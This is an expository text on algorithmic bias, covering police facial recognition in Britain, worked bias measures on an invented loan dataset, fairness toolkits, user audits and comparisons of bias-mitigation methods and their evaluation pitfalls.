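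The ministry also relied on people to catch mistakes. A trained operator must look at every possible match, and an investigator must find other evidence before acting. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead and not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

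Users can introduce a disparity before the software runs. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) covers checks in which officers photograph someone with a phone and search for the face in police databases. Officers in South Wales started such checks on 271 people in 2025. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of those people but about 7% of the local population, so a member of a minority was roughly four times as likely as a white person to be checked.

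Population may be the wrong comparison, because officers don't meet a random sample of residents. Ethnic minorities made up 11% of people arrested in the area, so the ratio falls to about two and a half when measured against arrests. But arrests also reflect whom officers choose to stop, so this comparison could understate the disparity. Both ratios would stay the same even if the algorithm were perfectly accurate.

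### Why bias in use is hard to trace

User-side bias appears after release, when many teams have moved on to other work. The practitioners Holstein and colleagues surveyed often learned of serious problems only after release. To measure user-side bias, a researcher needs to know what the system advised and what the person decided, and to estimate what the person would have decided without the advice. Laboratory studies get this estimate by randomly withholding the advice from some participants, but a court or hospital may be unwilling to do the same with real cases.

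Organisations often don't keep the necessary records. British police forces searched the custody photographs more than half a million times between 2018 and 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey, the forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. People whom police question and release may never learn that software suggested their names.

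Regulators can be just as uninformed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The South Wales figures became public because a campaign group requested them under freedom of information law, which generally doesn't apply to private employers or banks.

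Some effects leave no record even in a well-run organisation. Ueda and colleagues describe patients who distrust medical AI because of past exploitation of their communities, and so avoid care or withhold information. A hospital's log contains doctors' decisions only about the patients who came, so a later model trained on that log would have less information about those who stayed away.

Responsibility is also divided. In the British case, the company Cognitec supplied the algorithm and the Home Office bought it. The national police council set the threshold, local forces submitted the pictures, and individual officers decided whom to question. Cognitec's engineers could retrain the model, but they could not see when an officer skipped a check, and police forces could retrain only their officers.

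## Tools that detect bias in data

A team can check a dataset for bias before training a model on it. Most of the checks are simple calculations that compare groups, and several toolkits automate them. These checks can reveal differences between groups but can seldom explain them.

### Counting people and outcomes

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past loan applicants and plans to train a model on its loan officers' decisions.

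| | Applicants | Approved | Rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Group B | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |

Three basic measures need nothing more than this table:

group imbalance = (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2

difference in approval rates = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

ratio of approval rates = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Group imbalance doesn't measure outcomes. A value of zero means the groups are equal in size, which isn't the right target if group B makes up 40% of loan applicants. The difference in approval rates is the demographic parity gap, calculated from past decisions instead of predictions. The ratio of approval rates is the same calculation that New York City requires for hiring software.

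With only 100 applicants, the estimated difference is also imprecise. If they are a random sample, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.49.

AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, lists eight measures for a dataset. One is group imbalance, and the other seven compare outcomes. With only two possible outcomes, some of the seven duplicate each other. Total variation distance, for example, adds up the differences in the share of each outcome and halves the sum:

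½ × (|0.6 − 0.3| + |0.4 − 0.7|) = 0.3

This is the same as the difference in approval rates. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, the largest difference for any one outcome, is also 0.3. Reporting all eight figures for this table doesn't mean there are eight kinds of bias. The additional measures are more useful when there are several outcomes, such as a range of interest rates.

### Splitting the applicants by income

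The gap may shrink or reverse when the bank compares people with similar incomes. Here are two made-up ways in which the same 100 applicants could divide:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap shrinks** | | |
| Higher income | 32 of 40 (80%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Lower income | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 32 (19%) |
| **Gap reverses** | | |
| Higher income | 35 of 50 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
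| Lower income | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

In both cases, group B has a low overall approval rate mainly because more of its applicants have lower incomes. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* describes a way to summarise such a split in one number. The calculation starts with group B's share of all rejections minus its share of all approvals:

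28/52 − 12/48 = 0.29

The analyst repeats this within each income band and averages the results, weighting each band by its number of applicants. The average is 0.03 where the gap shrinks and −0.06 where it reverses. For the Berkeley admissions case, AWS gives a disparity of 0.14 before any split, because women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of accepted ones.

The bank can't determine from this calculation whether income is a fair basis for comparison. Income affects people's ability to repay, which is a reason to use it. But if employers pay group B less for the same work, comparing applicants within income bands leaves out the effect of that inequality. Splitting applicants by income also leaves fewer people in each comparison. With eight higher-income applicants in group B, one different decision would change their approval rate by 12.5 percentage points.

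### Looking for missing combinations

A coverage check looks for combinations of attributes that have too few examples. Suppose group B's 40 applicants include 15 women and nine people over 60, but only one woman over 60. Separate counts by sex and age would not reveal this gap. One example is too few for a model to learn much about women over 60 in group B, or for the bank to estimate the model's error rate for them.

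The number of attribute combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a table of 100 applicants leaves at least 924 of them empty. A list of every gap would be too long to be useful, so a coverage program can report just the broadest ones. If there are too few women over 60 in group B, there are also too few widowed women over 60 in group B, so the program doesn't need to list the narrower gap.

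An analyst still has to choose the minimum number of examples and decide which gaps matter, since some combinations are rare in real life and others are irrelevant to the task. Ceccon and colleagues' results on missing groups suggest that a combination with no examples is a greater concern for testing than for training, because nobody can measure a model's errors on people who are absent from the test data.

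### Checking for proxies

A model may still be able to distinguish groups after the column that records group membership is deleted. An analyst can check this with the proxy score from Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. The score is the share of random pairs, one person from each group, that a second model correctly tells apart using the remaining columns.

Suppose 48 of the 60 applicants in group A and 8 of the 40 in group B live in the north of a city, and the rest live in the south. If we pair a random applicant from A with a random applicant from B, then in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) the one from A lives in the north and the one from B in the south, so their addresses correctly identify which group each is in. In another 32%, both live in the same half of the city and a guess is right half the time. The score is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

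Testing the columns together is important. For instance, Ceccon and colleagues cite evidence that a whole browsing history can reveal someone's sex, although a single website visit reveals little about it. A high score shows that a model could treat the groups differently, but not that it will. The score isn't necessarily a sign of a fault, since a column such as income could predict both group membership and repayment.

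Analysts also use proxies deliberately when a dataset has no protected attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that a weak or incorrect link between the proxy and the real attribute can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. Both errors are possible with the addresses above. If approval within each group doesn't depend on where people live, about 56% of northern applicants and 38% of southern ones get loans. An analyst who treats "north" as group A and "south" as group B would then report a gap of 18 points instead of 30. If the bank instead approved 36 northerners from group A, plus eight northerners and four southerners from group B, the gap between north and south would be about 70 points.

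### Looking for wrong labels

Label bias is the hardest of these faults to detect because the dataset doesn't contain the correct labels. Group B's approval rate depends on how many applicants deserved a loan and how many of those the officers wrongly rejected. If the officers never approved anyone who didn't deserve a loan, then:

recorded approval rate = share who deserved approval × (1 − share of them wrongly rejected)

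Each of these combinations produces the same 12 approvals:

| Deserved approval | Wrongly rejected | Recorded as approved |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 40 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 of 40 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 of 40 | 0 | 12 |

The table alone can't show whether group B's lower rate reflects label bias or a real difference. Splitting it by income can't show this either, because a gap that remains between people with similar incomes could come from prejudice or from debts that the bank left out of the table.

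One response is to state the assumption explicitly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) treats the fair label as unobserved and the recorded label as a biased, noisy version of it. In its loan example, the labels are biased against one group only and also contain random errors. Colleagues can examine and dispute such a model, but stating an assumption doesn't show that it is true.

Other methods look for signs of wrong labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work that uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model. An analyst can use these estimates to choose which labels to recheck.

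Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure called separation difference. They train a model on part of the dataset and see how well it ranks people with favourable labels above people with unfavourable ones in the rest. The measure averages two comparisons:

- The first is how much better the model ranks people within group A than within group B.
- The second is how much better it ranks approved members of A above rejected members of B than approved members of B above rejected members of A.

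If the model correctly ranks 85% of pairs within A and 75% within B, the first comparison gives 0.10. If it correctly ranks 90% and 70% of the mixed pairs, the second gives 0.20. The separation difference is the average of the two, 0.15.

The idea is that if officers wrongly reject some good applicants in group B, similar people end up with different labels and the model has trouble separating them. But the same pattern can arise without prejudice if repayment in group B depends on something the bank doesn't record. The measure could also miss consistent prejudice. If officers rejected everyone in group B from certain neighbourhoods, a model trained on addresses might learn the rule and separate the labels very well.

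### The data bias profile

Ceccon and colleagues combine group imbalance, separation difference and the proxy score into a "data bias profile". An analyst can calculate all three from the dataset itself, without an unbiased dataset for comparison.

To test the measures, the researchers removed people and introduced wrong labels as in their other experiments, and in separate runs added a column correlated with the protected attribute. On nearly every dataset, each measure rose with the fault it was meant to detect and stayed fairly stable with the other two. The exception was COMPAS, where separation difference hardly changed as the number of wrong labels increased. The label and proxy measures also became unstable when the researchers removed almost the whole group.

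This is good evidence that the measures respond to added faults, but weaker evidence that they can identify faults in an untouched dataset, because nobody knows how many of the original labels were wrong. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish a distorted dataset from an accurate record of groups that differ.

They also show how a profile could guide the choice of remedy. The Adult data, with marital status as the protected attribute, had strong proxies and a high separation difference, while Folktables had low values for both. When the researchers removed the column most closely related to the protected attribute, unfairness fell sharply on Adult but barely changed on Folktables. Two datasets are too few to show how often a profile points to the right remedy.

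The profile has no thresholds for an acceptable level of bias, so it is more useful for comparing datasets than for approving one. It covers only three kinds of bias and two groups at a time. The researchers call it a prototype and also advise practitioners to compare several possible target labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness.

### Toolkits for datasets

Some toolkits can examine the loan table as it stands, while others expect a model's predictions.

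AI Fairness 360 measures bias in both datasets and models. Its upkeep has slowed. Version 0.6.1 came out on April 8, 2024, according to the *aif360* page on piwheels, a site that hosts Python packages. It was still the latest release on PyPI, the main public Python package index, in October 2026.

SageMaker Clarify, a paid AWS service, calculates the eight dataset measures and a separate set for predictions. AWS's *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)* explains how to compare the two. If a model trained on the loan table approves 65% of group A and 20% of group B, the gap has grown from 30 percentage points in the data to 45 in the predictions. This comparison helps separate bias already in the data from bias added in training. But a smaller approval gap doesn't rule out other problems, such as a larger difference in accuracy between the groups.

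AWS closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026 and plans no new features, according to its *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it. AWS advises others to calculate the measures themselves, since they are published formulas based on simple counts. That is reasonable for the arithmetic, but teams must still choose which groups to compare and which factors to treat as legitimate, as Clarify's users did.

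FairLens, an open-source Python library from the data company Synthesized, also works on tabular data and does not require a model. It looks for sensitive columns and their proxies, and it compares the distribution of outcomes across groups.

REVISE does a similar job for collections of images. Researchers at Princeton University designed it to look for patterns in the objects, people and places in the pictures. It could reveal, for example, that women appear mostly in indoor scenes, even if the collection contains equal numbers of women and men. It depends on labels for these features, so mistakes or stereotypes in the labels can affect its results.

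### Toolkits for predictions

Fairlearn includes measures of how a model affects different groups, according to its PyPI page. The project is more active than AI Fairness 360. Version 0.14.0 is dated June 7, 2026 on piwheels, and its release notes list mostly maintenance changes, such as support for a newer version of Python.

Aequitas, another open-source toolkit, requires a table with each person's real outcome, the model's output and at least one protected attribute. The *Aequitas* page from Safety CLI, a software security company, dates version 1.0.0 to January 30, 2024, and PyPI's *Aequitas* page still showed that version in May 2026. The *aequitas* page on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded only one code update in the year before the site's last check.

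Google's Fairness Indicators calculates measures such as false positive rates for different groups of users. It is part of the TensorFlow set of machine learning tools, which includes a separate tool for examining datasets.

Fairlearn is designed to assess a model's predictions, but a programmer can give it the bank's past decisions instead, and it will calculate the approval rates of 60% and 30%. The programmer must already have thought to check the data, however. Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, who developed the latest version of Aequitas, compared AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and two versions of Aequitas on 11 functions in 2024. Their list includes methods for changing training data but has no separate entry for inspecting it first.

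If a library is updated slowly, its formulas will still give the same results, but the software may stop working with a new version of Python.

### Dataset documentation

Some information about bias is not in the table. "Approved" could mean a loan officer's first decision or the result after an appeal. Staff might also have discouraged some people from applying. A bank can't recover these facts by counting rows, but the people who collected the data may know them.

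In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, documents that answer a set of questions about why a dataset exists, who collected and labelled it, how they did so and which uses would be unsuitable. Data cards and dataset nutrition labels serve similar purposes. Ceccon and colleagues observe that most such formats rely on written descriptions, and suggest adding figures like those in their profile. The descriptions and figures complement each other, since a high separation difference could lead a reader to check how people assigned the labels.

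Many dataset creators don't fill in the documentation forms. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed more than 7,000 dataset descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a complete description, compared with about 8% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data had the least text. These figures don't measure whether anyone reads the descriptions before training a model.

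### Audits by users

Other tools rely on users to notice problems in a system's output. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website for finding bias in image generators. Users can compare the pictures from two prompts side by side, look at examples from expert audits and see which groups other people have examined. They then report what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom.

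The researchers tested WeAudit with 45 students at an American university. After a short introduction, the students spent 40 minutes examining the image generator Stable Diffusion, and could continue on a discussion forum for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality.

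The students focused mostly on race and gender, which accounted for 37% and 32% of the tags for affected groups. No report combined education with disability, or sexual orientation with age. Students who looked at more expert examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). However, they often submitted close variations on the examples, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they discovered more.

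The researchers then asked 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers said they understood why the student considered the output harmful. In a few cases, most checkers did not understand a harm that every member of the research team recognised. The researchers suspect that these reports came from students from marginalised groups that were poorly represented among the checkers. A company that kept only the reports with majority support could discard some of the most useful ones.

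Ten industry practitioners reviewed WeAudit and said the reports would help them. But the study had no comparison group without WeAudit, and the practitioners did not use the reports to repair a product. The study therefore can't show how many more biases people find with the website, or how many of those biases developers would fix.

Companies that involve users in algorithm audits also face obstacles that a better website can't remove. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had tried such audits. The practitioners struggled to recruit people with relevant experience, and worried about bad publicity, privacy and legal problems.

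Their paper also describes Search Atlas, which compares Google results as they might appear in different countries; Dynabench, where people look for inputs that make a model fail; and IndieLabel, which helps users report possible biases to decision-makers.

### Which part of the loop each tool covers

The table assigns each tool to the arrows on which it can provide direct evidence.

| Tool | What people examine with it | Arrow |
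|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Datasets and predictions | Data to algorithm; algorithm to user |
| SageMaker Clarify | Datasets and predictions | Data to algorithm; algorithm to user |
| Data bias profile | Group sizes, labels and proxies | Data to algorithm |
| FairLens | Tables of data | Data to algorithm |
| REVISE | Image collections | Data to algorithm |
| Fairlearn | Predictions | Algorithm to user |
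| Aequitas | Predictions | Algorithm to user |
| Fairness Indicators | Predictions | Algorithm to user |
| Datasheets | Origins and intended uses of data | Data to algorithm; user to data |
| WeAudit, IndieLabel and Dynabench | Outputs that users judge | Algorithm to user |
| Search Atlas | Search results in different countries | Algorithm to user |

A check of the loan table may also detect user-to-data bias, because any past inequality in lending would contribute to the gap in approval rates. The check can't show that this inequality is the source, but a datasheet can if its author knows the history and records it.

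User audits do not measure user-side bias. The students who used WeAudit judged pictures, but nobody measured whether the pictures changed the students' beliefs or decisions. None of the tools in the table measures how a judge or recruiter acts on a model's advice.

Regular monitoring could give some warning of a feedback loop. A bank could calculate the gap in approvals every month and investigate if it grew after the model's release. AWS sold a tool for monitoring deployed models this way, but *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* announces that it too is closed to new customers. AWS now recommends open-source alternatives. A growing gap could also come from a change in who applies, so monitoring alone can't identify the cause.

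### Whether people find bias with these tools

Correctly calculating bias doesn't help if people overlook the result. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) asked 16 people to check models that rated employees' performance, using two versions of a tool. One version listed only the results flagged as possible bias, with the rest available on request. The other showed every result and highlighted the flagged ones.

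Participants often wanted to investigate results that the software had not flagged, but they tended to give those results less attention when they used the list. The researchers therefore recommend highlighting when there are few results and thoroughness matters, and a list when there are many results and a complete review is less important. They found no good answer for teams that need to check many results thoroughly.

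The tool calculated ten measures for each group, so combining two sexes with five ethnic groups would produce 100 results. It flagged any difference with a p-value below 0.05. Even if the model treated everyone alike, chance alone would produce about five flags. A serious difference could also go unflagged in a group too small for a reliable test.

Law and colleagues measured which results people chose to investigate, not whether they correctly identified bias. *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) came closer to testing detection. Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and gave 11 of them a datasheet as well. Those 11 consulted the datasheet and mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the participants without one. The study was small, and the participants knew that someone was listening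 as they described their thoughts, so the results may not show whether an engineer with a deadline would open the datasheet.

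## Tools that reduce bias in data, and how they perform in tests

A bank that finds a gap between groups in its loan records can change the records before it trains a model on them. It can give some records more weight, change the recorded outcomes or transform the variables. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists these as the main kinds of pre-processing. The bank can also add real or artificial records. Each method suits a different fault in the data, and none has performed best on every dataset.

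### Reweighing

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, gives each record a weight that depends on the person's group and outcome:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Each record's weight is the share of records that its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the combination's actual share. In the loan table, 60% of applicants belong to group A, and the officers approved 48% of all applicants. If approval were unrelated to group, approved members of A would make up 0.6 × 0.48 = 28.8% of the records. They actually make up 36%, so each gets a weight of 28.8 / 36 = 0.8.

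| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 36 | 28.8% | 36% | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Group A, rejected | 24 | 31.2% | 24% | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Group B, approved | 12 | 19.2% | 12% | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Group B, rejected | 28 | 20.8% | 28% | 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted approval rate is now 28.8 / 60 = 48% in group A and 19.2 / 40 = 48% in group B. During training, the program multiplies each record's error by its weight, so a mistake about an approved applicant counts twice as much in B as in A. The groups' total weights are still 60 and 40, so reweighing doesn't correct a difference in group size.

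Reweighing assumes that the two groups' approval rates should be equal, and the bank can't check that assumption from the table. In the earlier example where income explained most of the gap, officers approved 80% of higher-income applicants in A and 75% in B. After reweighing, those rates become 71% and 87%. Among lower-income applicants, the rates go from about 20% in each group to 13% in A and 33% in B. Reweighing has created a difference between people with similar incomes, and the bank would have to justify that difference as a correction for unequal pay or some other disadvantage.

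Even when reweighing makes the groups' weighted approval rates equal in the data, the model may still approve the groups at different rates. In this example, a model that approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50% would accept every higher-income applicant and reject all the others. It would approve 67% of A and 20% of B, both before and after reweighing.

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) reports similarly modest benefits. When the researchers added known biases to data and trained models offline on that data, reweighing had the second-best fairness result in 9 of 16 cases. It improved fairness in most cases, though not substantially, and made predictions worse in every scenario.

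### Other ways to change the data

Resampling copies or deletes records instead of weighting them, and it can also make the groups equal in size. If the bank deleted records until all four cells of the loan table were equal, it would keep 12 in each and lose 52 of its 100 records. If it copied records until every cell had 36, each approved applicant in B would appear three times, and a flexible model might memorise those 12 people instead of learning a general pattern.

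Synthetic examples are meant to avoid this repetition. A program might combine two approved applicants with incomes of $30,000 and $40,000 into an artificial one with $35,000. Fair-SMOTE builds examples from similar records like this and also removes labels that appear biased. Newer methods such as FairTabGAN, which *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) compares with its own method, train a neural network to generate whole records. But if the bank filled the smallest cell with combined records, 24 of its 36 approved applicants in B would be artificial, and all 24 would derive from the same 12 people, so the bank could not learn from them what other creditworthy members of B are like.

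Relabelling directly targets label bias. A program ranks applicants by how likely they seem to deserve approval. It then changes the highest-ranked rejections in group B to approvals and the lowest-ranked approvals in group A to rejections. In the loan table, seven changes in each group bring the approval rates to 48.3% and 47.5%.

The table doesn't show whether those changes correct real errors. If officers wrongly rejected 12 people in B, five errors would remain even if all seven changes there were correct. If they wrongly rejected nobody, all seven changes in B would be new errors. The ranking usually comes from a model trained on the same doubtful labels, so the method may also change the wrong people's labels.

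The disparate impact remover adjusts variables that act as proxies for group membership. It changes a variable's values until they have the same distribution in each group, but preserves the order within each group. Suppose three applicants in group A earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and three in group B earn $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. A full repair could give both groups the values $25,000, $35,000 and $45,000, so nobody could infer an applicant's group from income. But a person in B who earns $30,000 would then have the same repaired income as a person in A who earns $40,000, even though the person in A can afford a larger repayment.

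The remover usually works on one column at a time, so combinations of columns may still identify the groups. The bank would also have to repair the data of every new applicant, which requires knowing the applicant's group. In tests reported in *FairSHAP* (2025), the remover narrowed the demographic parity gap between men and women from 15.5 to 11.6 percentage points on the COMPAS data but widened it from 5.1 to 9.5 on German Credit. The German Credit figures had standard deviations of more than three points, so chance could explain much of that increase.

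Learned fair representations go further and replace all of a person's variables with new numbers, which a program chooses to preserve as much useful information as possible but reveal little about group membership. A more powerful model may still recover the group from these numbers, and a loan officer could not use them to explain a rejection in terms of income or debt. Like the disparate impact remover, this method does not change the labels, so the model still learns to imitate the officers' decisions, although the method can make it harder for the model to apply their prejudice to one group.

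Collecting more data from an under-represented group is the natural remedy, but if the same officers judged another 20 applicants from group B, they would probably approve about six, leaving the approval rate at 30%. The bank would learn more by approving some loans at random, as suggested earlier.

### How the alternatives to changing data work

A fairness constraint is an in-processing method. The training program looks for the model with the smallest error among those whose gap between groups stays within a limit, τ:

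minimise error, subject to gap ≤ τ

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) also describes a version that adds a penalty for unfairness to the error. In either version, the developer must choose how to measure the gap and how much of it to allow.

Group thresholds, a post-processing method, can equalise approval rates directly. In the income example, where reweighing changed no decisions, the bank could set a separate cut-off for each group, approving the 29 highest-scoring applicants in A and the 19 highest-scoring in B. This brings both rates close to 48%. However, two applicants with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group, which the law may forbid.

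| Method | Fault it suits best | Where the team needs group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Biased labels, if the true rates are equal | Training data |
| Resampling and synthetic examples | Under-representation | Training data |
| Relabelling | Label bias | Training data |
| Disparate impact remover | Proxies | Training data and new cases |
| Learned fair representations | Proxies | Training data; new cases in some versions |
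| Targeted collection | Under-representation | Enough information to find the missing people |
| Fairness constraint | A gap in the chosen measure, whatever its source | Training data |
| Group thresholds | A gap in the chosen measure, whatever its source | Test data and new cases |

### Comparisons on the same data

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), pre-processing works with almost any model but can destroy legitimate patterns in the data. In-processing typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and post-processing avoids retraining. Recent tests only partly support these claims.

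Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight methods on the Adult, COMPAS and Credit datasets. Credit covers 30,000 bank customers who might default on a payment. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on three random splits of each dataset and averaged the results. The table gives their figures for sex as the protected attribute and omits two methods that combine several models. Accuracy is a percentage. The parity and opportunity gaps measure departures from demographic parity and equal opportunity, in percentage points.

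| Method | Family | Adult: accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.9 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 64.6 | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Correlation tuning | Pre | 84.5 | 13.3 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Training data debugging | Pre | 84.4 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 65.2 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| FairMask | Pre | 84.9 | 17.6 | 8.4 | 64.5 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
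| Adversarial training | In | 84.1 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 65.0 | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| Equalized odds adjustment | Post | 82.6 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 60.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Reject option classification | Post | 77.6 | 3.6 | 15.7 | 64.7 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Correlation tuning, which weakens the statistical link between the protected attribute and the rest of the data, narrowed both gaps on both datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, which changes only the model's uncertain decisions, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on Adult but did not lower it on COMPAS.

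Adversarial training gave the weakest support to the claim for in-processing. In this method, a second model is trained to predict a person's group from the main model's predictions, and the main model is trained to make that harder. It cut the parity gap on Adult by almost three-quarters but more than doubled the opportunity gap. On COMPAS, it widened both gaps when the groups were defined by sex but halved both when they were defined by race, so a team that tested it for race and then relied on it for sex would have made its product less fair.

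On the Credit dataset, reject option classification widened the parity gap between men and women from 2.1 to 2.7 points and reduced accuracy by 2.6 points. Trying to fix a small gap can therefore widen it and make the model less accurate.

This comparison included only one in-processing method and no reweighing. The boundaries between the families are also unclear. Li and colleagues count FairMask as pre-processing, but some of them had earlier described it as post-processing because it changes the protected attribute in new cases just before the model makes a prediction.

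Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested reweighing and a fairness constraint on Adult, COMPAS, a newer census dataset from Utah and artificial data with known biases. In their main results, which used synthetic records made with differential privacy, reweighing improved fairness steadily but often made predictions measurably worse. Two post-processing methods, reject option classification and equalized odds adjustment, tended to give the best balance between fairness and accuracy. The fairness constraint kept predictions close to those of an untreated model but reduced the gaps between groups less. The noise added for privacy may affect some methods more than others, so this ranking might not hold for a bank's real records.

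Average results can also hide who gains and who loses. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, including reweighing and Fair-SMOTE, on 44 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model. Depending on the method, the share of favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group rose significantly and by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks. For the advantaged group, it fell significantly and by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. In earlier studies of image and language tasks, some methods narrowed gaps by reducing performance for everyone.

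A trade-off like this is unavoidable if a bank has money for only 48 loans. With equal approval rates, group B gains seven loans and group A loses seven. The researchers also tried applying the best method to disadvantaged groups alone. This preserved the advantaged groups' results, and the overall rate of favourable predictions was on average only one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. A lender using this approach would fund about one more loan per 100 applicants and would have to justify treating the groups differently.

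The accuracy figures in all these tests also need care, because researchers measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. In Blum and Stangl's hiring problem, the correct rule contradicted 60 records, so a standard test would have scored it below a prejudiced one. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* generalises this point by describing a fair world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, and argues that accuracy and fairness no longer conflict when measured there. Nobody can observe that world, so a team must approximate it using assumptions about which differences are unjust.

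### How poor testing can mislead

In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) showed that some disagreement between earlier studies could come from careless testing. They inspected the code of a well-known comparison by Friedler and colleagues and found that Friedler's team had chosen the settings of fairness methods by looking at results on the test data, which can make the methods look better than they would on new data. Friedler's team had also left the ordinary models at their default settings and deleted every record with a missing value.

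*FairPrep* measured the effect of default settings by training 1,344 models on German Credit with 16 random splits of the data. It combined logistic regression and decision trees with reweighing, the disparate impact remover and two post-processing methods. In many cases, models with properly chosen settings were more accurate, and their fairness varied less between splits. Some of the instability attributed to fairness methods may therefore have come from badly fitted models.

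Ordinary data preparation also affected results. On a dataset of 118 firefighters seeking promotion, logistic regression often got fewer than half of its predictions right unless the researchers first put the numerical variables on a common scale. Decision trees performed equally well with or without this scaling.

Deleting incomplete records can remove more people from some groups than from others. In the version of the Adult dataset that Schelter and colleagues used, 2,399 of 32,561 records had missing values, and the country of birth was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Filling in the missing values let the models make predictions for these people, with little effect on the ratio of favourable predictions between groups. An evaluation that leaves out incomplete records can't measure how well a model treats the people in them.

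Newer studies can have the same kind of problem. Li and colleagues found that earlier tests of fairness methods for language models had used test data with equal numbers from each group and outcome. When they tested eight such methods on the Adult dataset, the average parity gap was about 5.4 percentage points on balanced test data and 12.8 on a random sample. A bank's applicants won't be evenly split by group and outcome, so the random-sample figure is more relevant.

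### Whether ordinary data preparation is enough

Developers already scale variables, fill in missing values and balance datasets. If these steps reduced bias as well as specialised methods do, many teams could improve fairness without learning a new toolkit. *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs* (Voria, Di Matteo and colleagues, 2024) is a published plan to test whether they do, using a program called FATE.

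FATE starts with random combinations of six kinds of data preparation: two ways of scaling variables, resampling, clustering, weighting and matching similar people across groups. It trains a model on each version of the data and scores it for fairness and performance. It then combines parts of the best candidates, makes some random changes and repeats the process for many generations. The researchers compare the best combinations with reweighing, Fair-SMOTE and the disparate impact remover on German Credit, Adult and a heart disease dataset.

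The planned score has a flaw. It subtracts a measure of unfairness from a measure of performance:

score = 0.5 × performance − 0.5 × unfairness

Unfairness is the sum of the parity gap, the opportunity gap and the ratio of favourable predictions between the groups. In a fair model, both gaps should be zero but the ratio should be 1, so a perfectly equal model has an unfairness of 1. A model that approves 10% of group A and nobody in group B, with an opportunity gap of 20 points, has an unfairness of only 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3, so it scores as fairer than the equal model under the formula as written. The researchers would need to subtract 1 from the ratio first, as members of their research group did in a later study.

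Two other details of the plan could favour FATE. The plan doesn't mention setting aside data that the search never sees, so the winning combinations could look better than they are, which is the fault *FairPrep* warned about. Its timings also cover applying the chosen steps and training the model, but apparently not the search, in which FATE would evaluate 500 candidates in each of 500 generations at the largest settings.

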